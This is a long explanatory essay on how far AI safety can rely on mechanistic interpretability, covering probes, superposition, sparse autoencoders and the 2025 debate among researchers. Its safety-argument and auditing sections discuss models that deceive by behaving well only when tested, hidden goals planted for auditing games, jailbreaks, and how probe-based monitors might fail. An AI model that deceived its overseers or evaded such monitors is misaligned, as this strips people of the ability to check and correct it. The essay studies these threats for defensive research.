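# How much AI safety should rely on mechanistic interpretability

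## What the field set out to do and why safety researchers backed it

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the numbers inside neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, to explain how these models produce their outputs. Researchers worried about dangerous AI took up the subject because they hoped to check whether a model is safe by examining how it works, as well as by watching what it does. Researchers, including some who built the field, now disagree about how much to rely on this approach.

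A neural network uses two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. The parameters determine what arithmetic the model does, and they stay fixed once training ends. A large language model has billions of them. The activations change with each prompt. The model converts the prompt's text into lists of numbers, then multiplies and adds them in successive layers. The list each layer outputs is that layer's activations, and each position in the list is roughly a neuron.

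Anyone with a copy of the model can print all of these numbers, but knowing what they mean is harder because of how developers make models. Training begins with random parameters. A program shows the network an example, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After an enormous number of adjustments the network can translate French or recognise dogs, though nobody has chosen the method it uses. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A high score at the end of training shows that the answers were right, but many different internal procedures could have produced them. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, compared training to evolution in a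 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast. Both build intricate things through small adjustments, and nothing in either process favours results that humans can easily understand.

### Directions, probes and steering vectors

A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of ten thousand marks a point in a space with ten thousand dimensions. Much of the field relies on the observation that concepts often correspond to directions in such a space, with a concept growing stronger or weaker along its direction. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". A direction can be a mixture of many neurons and need not line up with any one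 of them.

Suppose a layer had only two activations. Two prompts that the model refuses give (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two that it answers give (1, 3) and (0, 2). A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples like these. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Here, weights of 1 and −1 with a threshold of 0 separate the two groups. A new prompt with activations (5, 2) scores 5 − 2 = 3, which is above the threshold, so the probe predicts a refusal. A prompt with (1, 2) scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the probe predicts an answer.

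A steering vector uses a direction to change the model instead of reading it. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, adding twice the direction (1, −1) to (1, 3), the activations for a prompt the model would answer, gives (3, 1), the same activations that a refused prompt produced. If the later layers rely on this direction, the model will now refuse a harmless question, and subtracting the direction from a refused prompt's activations should make the model answer it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a paper led by Andy Arditi, which found that refusal in language models does have a single direction of this kind.

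Probes and steering vectors support claims of different strength. A successful probe shows that information about refusal is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about a concept on six levels, and a probe's success is near the bottom. The second-highest level requires changing the concept and seeing the behaviour change through the expected pathway. The highest requires an account that predicts what the model will do in situations the account was not fitted to.

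Both tools are also limited to concepts that researchers have already thought of. A probe for refusal, for example, doesn't reveal concepts that nobody has labeled.

### Taking networks apart

Ambitious reverse engineering is the attempt to understand nearly everything a model computes. Researchers break the network into parts and work out what each part does, without deciding beforehand what they expect to find.

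Chris Olah and his team at OpenAI made the early case for mechanistic interpretability with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. They gave seven lines of evidence that the neurons detect curves. For example, when they rotated an image, one curve neuron stopped responding as its neighbour became active. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of how it worked, and it behaved much like the original. Deeper in the network, they traced circuits, which are small groups of neurons and the connections between them. One circuit processed left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways, then joined them into a detector that responded to heads facing either way.

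This surprised many people, who thought of neural networks as black boxes. A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, described the hope that if every neuron had a meaning and the connections formed meaningful circuits, this would open a path to completely reverse engineering neural networks. But in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions.

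The cleanest success came from a much smaller network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer (a miniature of the design behind chatbots) to add two numbers modulo 113, a prime. This is clock arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours: 100 + 50 makes 150, which is 37 after one full turn. By studying the parameters, Nanda worked out that the network had arrived at a method nobody had given it:

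1. It places the inputs *a* and *b* on circles by computing the sine and cosine of *wa* and *wb* for a handful of frequencies *w*. Each *w* equals 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, so the pattern repeats every 113 steps.
2. It multiplies these values together to get the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), using the school identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and its partner for sines.
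3. For every candidate answer *c* from 0 to 112, it forms cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) by a second identity of the same type.
4. It adds up these cosines over all the frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

The main network used five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With *a* = 100 and *b* = 50 again, the correct answer is *c* = 37, so *a* + *b* − *c* is 113. That is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all five cosines equal 1 and, counting them equally, the total is 5. For *c* = 38 the total is about −2. Using several frequencies helps because one alone gives near-ties. With *k* = 14 only, the wrong answer 45 would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. With all five, 45 scores about 1.4 against 5, because the cosines all peak together only at the correct answer.

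The result is persuasive because Nanda and colleagues tested it. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's output sharply raised its error, while deleting everything except those five cut the error by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network with the formulas they had inferred, which raised the error by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures, so the method is not limited to one network design.

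Another finding bears on safety. The network first memorised its training examples, then rather suddenly began to get unseen sums right after about 10,000 passes through the data. Measurements of its internals showed that the trigonometric method had been forming gradually between roughly pass 1,400 and pass 9,400. The error on both training and unseen sums stayed flat during that period, so somebody who looked only at the scores would have thought nothing was happening.

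Nanda and colleagues noted that this toy example took a great deal of manual effort to analyze, and that their measurements applied to one small task, whereas larger models use more circuits on much harder tasks.

### The safety argument

The case for relying on mechanistic interpretability begins with a weakness of testing. A model with an aim its developers would reject could behave well in every test and differently afterwards, if it could tell tests from real use. Nanda said on the podcast AXRP in 2023 that it may be hard to tell whether a capable system does the right thing because it shares our aims or because it has learned to deceive. By 2025 he was saying that models were already good at recognising tests. More tests of the same sort do not help much, since a deceptive model and an honest one would give the same answers.

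If one model tells the truth because it is honest and another because it has worked out that someone is watching, their internals would still differ. The second performs some computation that the first does not, and researchers can inspect the parameters and activations involved. This premise is hard to deny, but the difference need not take a form that anyone would recognise. Nanda has raised the possibility that deception emerges from many simple rules of thumb rather than being a tidy concept with its own direction.

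The argument so far gives researchers a reason to look inside a model. To conclude that the model is safe, they also need to assume that explaining almost everything in it would reveal any deception. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, makes this assumption explicit. They wanted confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive, and thought that a promising tool would be the ability to list every feature, meaning every basic concept the network computes with. With a complete list, researchers could begin to make claims of the form "no circuit in this model does such-and-such", and so catch even problems that nobody had thought to test for.

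Only this premise depends on near-complete understanding, and the guarantee fails without it. A single discovery is enough to find deception, but ruling it out requires researchers to account for every place it could be. If they had explained 99% of a model with 100 billion parameters, measured crudely by parameter count, the unexplained part would still have a billion parameters, 20,000 times as many as the largest circuit Olah could point to in 2021.

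Olah thought something close to full understanding was possible. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post in which the safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave his own interpretation of Olah's position, describes a process that would turn a network into code humans could read, perhaps as much code as the whole Linux kernel. Both men also saw benefits short of a guarantee of safety. Hubinger's post ranks first the "mulligan", or second try, in which developers inspect a model before release, find that it has learned something dangerous, throw it away and train another. The post adds that this works as long as the model is not actively trying to fool the tools. Two years later, Olah described to 80,000 Hours a range of outcomes he hoped for. In the most ambitious, people understand everything in a powerful system and can be confident that nothing in it is unsafe. In the next, they understand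 one aspect of it, such as whether it is being manipulative right now. In the least ambitious, they catch some problems some of the time. The two weaker outcomes do not depend on near-full understanding being possible, but they would not guarantee that a system is safe.

### Superposition

Researchers had already met the first serious obstacle to listing everything when they studied the image models. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues also found a neuron that detected only cars, and found that the next layer spread that concept over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Mixtures like these make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that connection stands for 25 possible relationships.

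Olah and colleagues proposed superposition as the explanation, meaning that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A small example from Shi and colleagues shows how this can work. Three arrows of length 1 lie on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart, and each stands for a concept, so there are three concepts in two dimensions. The reading for each concept is how far the activations point along its arrow, with negative results treated as zero. If only the first concept is present, the results are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the recovery is perfect. If the first two are present together, each of their readings is only ½. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activations are the same as when no concept is present.

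The scheme is worthwhile when concepts are rare enough that they seldom occur together, and most concepts are rare. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training tiny networks on artificial data. When concepts occurred often, a network with two dimensions represented only the two most important, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it represented five, arranged as a pentagon. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

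This creates two problems for safety. First, researchers cannot get the complete list of concepts by going through the neurons one by one, and the premise that deception would have nowhere to hide depends on having that list. Second, simple checks become less trustworthy. Activations can resemble those of known deceptive examples merely because two unrelated directions overlap. A probe can also fail to detect a concept that is present. Shi and colleagues work through a case in which a linear probe never recovers more than half of the variation in a concept, while a slightly more flexible readout recovers nearly all of it when the concept is rare.

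Elhage and colleagues saw several ways to deal with superposition. Developers might train models without it, though those models would probably perform much worse. Researchers might instead take an ordinary model and recover its hidden list of directions afterwards. The second option doesn't change the model, and the field put much of its effort into it, chiefly through sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a few active items from a large learned list. Elhage and colleagues warned in 2022 that this would be a massive engineering problem for a very large model, and that nobody would know in advance how many concepts to look for.

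### Two questions about one bet

Deciding how much AI safety should rely on mechanistic interpretability involves two questions. The first is what share of safety researchers and money the field should get. The second is how far a company may rely on interpretability findings when it decides whether to release a model. A young science might deserve generous funding because it could pay off in five years, even if its findings should have almost no influence on a release decision this month. Conversely, a probe that two people built in a few weeks might be worth including in a company's safety checks. Evidence that the tools cannot certify a model as safe is a strong reason not to rely on them, but it weakens the case for funding only to the extent that certification was the reason for the funding.

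The available figures for the size of the field are rough. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that it had grown to "a couple of hundred people"; his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put it at a handful five years earlier. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that AI safety as a whole has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Mechanistic interpretability's share of technical safety research is probably lower than the roughly one third these figures imply. Nanda's figure was a remark in conversation and may well include academics whom a census of safety organisations would miss, and McAleese conceded to a reader that he had overlooked some organisations, so his total is likely too low.

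*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on one strand of the field, which applies light tools such as probes and steering vectors to concrete safety problems. That would be 5 to 10% of McAleese's technical total. All of these figures measure staffing, not funding.

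## How sparse autoencoders were tested and why DeepMind cut back on them

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the field's main attempt to recover the concepts that superposition mixes together. Researchers train an SAE on the activations that a language model produces while reading billions of words, usually at a single layer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define Google DeepMind's version with two equations and a loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. With the symbols slightly simplified, they are:

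- Encoder: f = σ(Ex + b)
- Decoder: x̂ = Df + c
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here x is the list of activations, E and D are tables of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. The encoder turns x into a much longer list, f, with one entry for every item the SAE has learned. The function σ sets each entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, so only a few items are active on any one word. The decoder multiplies each active item's direction, which is a column of D, by its entry in f and adds up the results to give x̂, an approximation of x. The first term of the loss is the squared error of that approximation, and the second is λ times the number of active items.

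The loss does not measure whether an item is meaningful. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that researchers wanted interpretable concepts but nobody could define those mathematically, whereas sparsity has a precise definition that a computer can optimise. Sparsity was also expected to favour interpretable concepts because most concepts are rare, so a direction that matters a lot on a few words and not at all elsewhere is more likely than an arbitrary mixture to be a concept. Researchers optimised sparsity and then read the texts on which each item was active to work out what, if anything, it meant.

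Nanda uses the word "elephant" to show how training for sparsity can change what an SAE's items mean. Suppose a model represents "starts with E" as the direction (1, 0) and "is the word elephant" as (0, 1). The word "echo" then produces the activations (1, 0), and "elephant" produces (1, 1). An SAE with these two directions needs two active items for "elephant", which gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. Training can lower that penalty by changing the second direction to (1, 1), which covers both facts, and by having the encoder compute the first item as the first activation minus the second. The first item is now 1 on "echo" and 0 on "elephant", so it means "starts with E but is not elephant". The SAE still reproduces both words' activations perfectly, but the penalty for "elephant" falls to λ.

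Researchers call this feature absorption. A large SAE has many such exceptions. For example, separate items for Einstein and Feynman can each absorb "male scientist", so the general item covers only the remaining male scientists. If the concept were deception, a monitor that tracked only the general item would miss every special case with its own item. A variant called the Matryoshka SAE limits how sparse the result can become, and Nanda said it substantially reduced the problem.

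### The excitement and the bill

Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders began in 2023 with two papers, one by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues and one by a team at Anthropic. Both showed that this fairly simple method could find features nobody had specified in advance. Even in a tiny one-layer model, the Anthropic team found three separate features for Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, including one that was active only when the encoded data was ordinary text. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude and strengthened it until the chatbot mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer, including a recipe for spaghetti. It looked as if researchers might soon turn unreadable lists of numbers into readable lists of concepts and automate the labelling. Nanda also pointed out that such demonstrations were weak evidence, because people saw the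 one that worked and didn't know whether the same could be done with the Statue of Liberty.

DeepMind invested heavily in SAEs. In 2024 its Gemma Scope release gave outside researchers more than 400 of them, with over 30 million learned features in total, for Gemma 2, a family of models that anyone can download. Lieberum and colleagues estimated that the work used over 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, which Google DeepMind (2024) compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

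Researchers could not easily tell what this had achieved, because nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check an SAE against. They could measure how much of the model's performance remained when they replaced its activations with the SAE's approximation. Nanda considered these numbers nearly meaningless, because nobody knows whether catching deception would require preserving 90% or 99% of the performance.

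### The harmful-intent experiment

Nanda's team tested SAEs on a task that people cared about and that had known right answers. The task was to detect from a model's activations whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose, even when the user had added a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in a March 2025 post, *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*.

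The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking the model only to count the words in them. This gave 4,046 training examples. The main test used another 3,850 examples from different collections, with two jailbreaks and two innocent transformations that were not used in training. The team tended to use weaker jailbreaks for training, to make the test harder.

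DeepMind's researchers expected probes built on SAEs to cope better with new jailbreaks than ordinary linear probes. An ordinary linear probe uses every activation and can fit accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features should have had less room to do so. The scores below are AUROCs, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5.

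| Classifier | Prompts like those in training | Unseen collections and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Best single SAE item | Much worse; could not fit the training set | Below the linear probe, though close in some cases after extra training on chats |
| Up to 50 SAE items | Near-perfect with enough items (5 to 20) | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
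| Linear probe on the SAE's approximation | About 0.002 below the linear probe | 0.04 to 0.05 below the linear probe |

The team suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so they trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap. The last row of the table is the most informative because it compares the same kind of classifier on the same prompts, before and after the activations pass through the SAE. The drop in performance means that the SAE discarded information about harmful intent, and that losing it mattered mostly on unfamiliar prompts.

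SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in an early version of the data: only the harmless collection contained questions. The team noticed this because an SAE feature for question marks separated the two groups suspiciously well. They fixed the data before running the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the correction.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment did not test what the team claimed. Even a perfect SAE, with every concept cleanly separated and nothing missing, might not produce a classifier that generalises better than a linear probe. He thought the result counted against a hypothesis about classifiers that use few concepts, a hypothesis that had never had strong support. Smith and colleagues partly agree, conceding that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case the SAE could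 describe the model correctly and still do worse than the probe. A member of the team replied to Marks that SAEs should be useful on tasks people care about, and that a wide gap was a bad sign whichever explanation was right. Both points seem correct. The experiment provides little evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts, but it is good evidence against using them for this task.

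### What the probe's score leaves open

The linear probe detects when a user is asking for something harmful, which is different from detecting that the model itself intends harm. Its score of 0.999 means that, on average, about one harmless prompt in a thousand scores higher than a given harmful one, not that the probe catches 99.9% of attacks. If a service handled a million harmless prompts a day, about a thousand of them would score higher than a given harmful prompt, on average. Real traffic might be easier to classify, since the team deliberately included harmless prompts that look harmful.

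The larger uncertainty is how well the probe would withstand determined attackers. The jailbreaks in the test were designed to stop the model from refusing, not to hide the harm from a probe. According to Nanda, the probe succeeded because a jailbroken model still represents the request as harmful but fails to refuse it, and the probe reads the activations before that failure. He told 80,000 Hours that people had had little opportunity to attack probe-based monitors and that their robustness in real use was a crucial open question. The test used a fixed set of 3,850 examples, so it did not measure resistance to an attacker who can see which prompts get blocked and keep rewording them.

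### A wider comparison

A single task could have suited SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods, including the logistic regression behind most linear probes, improved results. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, which guards against trying many SAEs and reporting the luckiest. In the two conditions where validation data would be misleading, they compared the SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

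- With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.
- With scarce data, from 2 to 1,024 training examples, adding SAEs brought no meaningful improvement at any size.
- With unbalanced data, where "yes" examples made up anything from 5% to 95% of the total, there was again no improvement.
- With up to half of the training labels flipped at random, the SAE probe did no better than logistic regression.
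- On eight datasets whose test examples differed in kind from the training examples, logistic regression generalised better.

In one failure from the last group, an item that seemed to mean "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier Anthropic result in which SAE probes had slightly outperformed the baselines. In their own data, SAE probes that read only the last word of a prompt beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes used every word, as Anthropic's had, this rose to 19.6%. The figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use every word in a sensible way, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing SAE probes with weak baselines.

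This study and DeepMind's are not fully independent. Nanda was the senior author of this study and led the DeepMind team, Rajamanoharan worked on both, and both used Gemma Scope. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model with SAEs from another group. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate evaluation by Wu and colleagues that covered 500 concepts. In that evaluation, logistic regression and asking a language model each beat SAEs at detecting a concept, and prompting beat SAEs at getting a model to talk about one.

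### Sanity checks

These results left open whether SAEs were finding real concepts that happened not to help with classification. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by building artificial activations from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of directions and level of sparsity.

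When some directions occurred far more often than others, as concepts do in real text, all four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered directions were common ones. When every direction was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none, so the failure is not inevitable. Still, a safety researcher might be looking for a rare direction, and accounting for most of the variation does not show that an SAE has found it.

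Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on real language models, comparing normal SAEs with versions they had partly prevented from learning. In the mildest version, each of the decoder's directions had to stay close to its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. Interpretability here means how well a language model could use an item's label to predict when the item would be active. The restricted SAEs scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a single item had to identify a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts such as which country Paris is in.

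"Close to random" overstates the restriction somewhat. The rule required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the random starting direction, which leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, and it placed no limits on what the encoder could learn. Versions with completely frozen directions did worse than a normal SAE at approximating the activations (0.58 against 0.85) and at editing, but matched it at identifying concepts in at least one setting (both scored 0.70). With tens of thousands of directions, some will track any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the field's measurements, not a verdict on SAEs. The criticism affects favourable results most, because a high score on these measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found anything real.

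### Searching without knowing the target

The best evidence for SAEs comes from tasks where nobody could have trained a probe, because nobody knew what to look for. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden goal, and several teams of researchers competed to identify it. Only some teams could use SAEs. Most teams succeeded, and a team with SAEs won. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that one member of the winning team, in New York, finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Those colleagues formed a separate team, which he said did less well.

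This is much closer to what safety researchers want than classifying headlines is. But the contest involved only one model and a few teams, too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it. Semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, also proved a good baseline in the same game, which Marks later listed as another reason for caution. He took this mainly as a sign that researchers can learn more from training data without interpretability than he had realised. Semantic search requires access to that data, which a developer checking its own model normally has but an outside auditor may not.

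SAEs have also done well at generating hypotheses about collections of text. For example, a researcher might use thousands of news headlines and their click rates to study what makes a headline popular. An SAE trained on numerical representations of the headlines supplies a long list of candidate properties. The researcher keeps those that predict clicks and has a language model describe them. Peng and colleagues give protest, economic inequality and "how to" instructions as examples of what such an SAE learned. The field already had baselines and agreed measures for this task, and Nanda said that SAEs beat the alternatives on quality, speed and cost. But this is a success at studying data, which gives little evidence about whether SAEs can reveal a model's goals.

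In Nanda's summary, SAEs help when researchers do not know what they are looking for, but do worse than simpler methods when they do. Peng and colleagues, whose group includes the headline study's lead author, independently reach nearly the same conclusion. They attribute the worse results to the fact that an SAE's approximation contains less information than the original activations, which gives a probe trained on those activations with good labels an advantage.

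The evidence mostly supports the second half of the summary, with exceptions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that many labels were wrong in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A single SAE item classified the mislabelled sentences considerably more accurately than a probe trained on the faulty labels. How far SAEs fall behind other methods can also depend on the set-up. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies, including one on steering a model to answer in a chosen language. In that study, an ordinary steering vector scored 84.5 and an SAE-based one 42.3, but the two acted on different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference.

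SAEs can clearly find things researchers weren't looking for, but other methods often can too. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find flaws in datasets, then got the same results by checking which texts an ordinary probe responded to most strongly. In a simpler auditing exercise that Nanda supervised, researchers trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it. Both SAEs and methods that didn't examine the model's internals recovered the word fairly often.

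Marks thinks the summary also omits an important case, where researchers know what worries them but cannot collect examples that isolate it. A model that tells people what it believes and one that tells them what they want to hear may give identical answers on every example anyone can label. He and his colleagues had used SAE features to remove the influence of gender from a classifier without data labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on that task, which made it a weaker demonstration but did not undermine the argument behind it. Someone replying in the same discussion doubted that the problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. Deception could plausibly be such a case, and no published comparison settles how well SAEs would handle it.

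### What DeepMind stopped doing

Smith and colleagues announced that they were deprioritising fundamental SAE research, meaning work on understanding and improving the method, "for the moment". They based this on the harmful-intent experiment and on other groups' reports that SAEs had failed at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks. They reasoned that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simple methods. They thought the field had over-invested in SAEs, and moved to other topics, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive.

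The DeepMind team kept SAEs as a tool, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour, and said that others should keep working on the method's limitations instead of trying to improve approximation scores. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had made the post slightly provocative to help shift the field's attention, and that people often misread it as a claim that SAEs do not work.

The team's next release fits his account. In December 2025 it released SAEs and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and over a trillion trained parameters. The team used a version of the Matryoshka method to reduce feature absorption. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental research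 on SAEs remains deprioritised. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2* that the team built more SAEs because of a surge of work by researchers who were using them to study models' behaviour and trace their circuits.

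## The 2025 argument over what interpretability can promise

In April 2025, a month after DeepMind announced that it was cutting back on SAE research, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole AI field to do more interpretability. *The Urgency of Interpretability* described his goal as an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a state-of-the-art model, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat any problems they found with further training, and scan it again.

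Amodei said he would bet strongly on the field reaching that point within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so he saw a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. To improve the odds, Amodei called for more researchers, rules that make companies disclose how they test their models, and export controls on chips to China. He argued the controls could give democracies a lead of a year or two, some of which they could spend on interpretability.

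Amodei's optimism came from recent results. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and had begun to trace circuits in language models. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, and then one for Austin. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them. He expected models to contain millions of circuits, and Anthropic's researchers had found only a small number by hand. The 2027 goal went far beyond these results, though it was more modest than the guarantee of safety that some researchers had once hoped for.

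### The case for scaling down

In May, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argued for the opposite policy in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Hendrycks and Hiscott pointed out that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing molecules. Scientists usually make progress on complex systems, where huge numbers of parts interact weakly, by studying large-scale patterns, and the two thought AI models were systems of this kind.

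Their most precise argument is that an advanced model probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind. The model's parameters fill terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the compression would be about a billion to one. If that were possible, they reasoned, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but the ambitious researchers were not hoping for one. The readable code that Hubinger described in 2019 might have been as long as the Linux kernel. The argument also doesn't rule out short answers to narrower questions about a huge model, such as whether it is lying right now.

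Their point about edge cases is harder to answer. Any summary leaves out exceptions, and the unusual situations that no simple rule covers are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed methods that had excited people and then disappointed them. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, but they barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to a different kind in another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months on a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components they identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and wanted the field to get fewer resources.

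That verdict is too harsh. One of their examples was DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment, but the linear probe that beat SAEs there also reads a model's activations. Their preferred alternative, representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop, works with activations too. It looks for patterns across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for instance to make a model more honest. Nanda counts probes as interpretability, so part of this dispute is about what "interpretability" covers. The essay mainly criticized ambitious reverse engineering, and Nanda had also become pessimistic about that.

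### Cells, atoms and neurons

Wiblin put a blunter version of the weather argument to Nanda, which he had heard from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. On this view, studying neurons to understand a model's behaviour is like using particle physics to explain the Second World War. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that it is easy to invent an analogy for a position you already hold. He then offered one of his own, that chemotherapy works by targeting cells that divide quickly, even though cells are tiny compared with bodies. His stronger reply was that models sometimes have directions for ideas as abstract as economic forces in wartime Britain, whereas no atom corresponds to those forces. He conceded that the field had fixated on one level of analysis, and said he had become less confident that he could predict which level would be useful.

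Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the comparison with biology should encourage researchers. He points out that biologists haven't given up, and that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Nanda's favourite example of this advantage is activation patching, in which researchers rerun a model with one part changed, as neuroscientists cannot do with a human brain. A researcher asks a model what sport Babe Ruth played, but replaces the activations in one part of the model with those from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the relevant knowledge.

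Access like this makes experiments much easier. But it does not shorten the explanation, so it does not affect the argument about length.

### Why Nanda stopped expecting guarantees

In May, Nanda published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* in a personal capacity. He had meant to rebut the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, which he had once believed himself. He corrected the post after rereading Amodei's essay and seeing that it did not explicitly make that claim. He explained his reasons at more length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in July and released in September.

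One reason is that models use concepts nobody expects. Nanda did not expect to find trigonometry in the network that did modular addition, and a researcher who goes in expecting something else can easily find evidence for it. He said this had happened to him with a paper he supervised, which seemed to confirm his hypothesis about how small networks do a mathematical task. A second paper found that the first had missed several important things, and a third found gaps in both.

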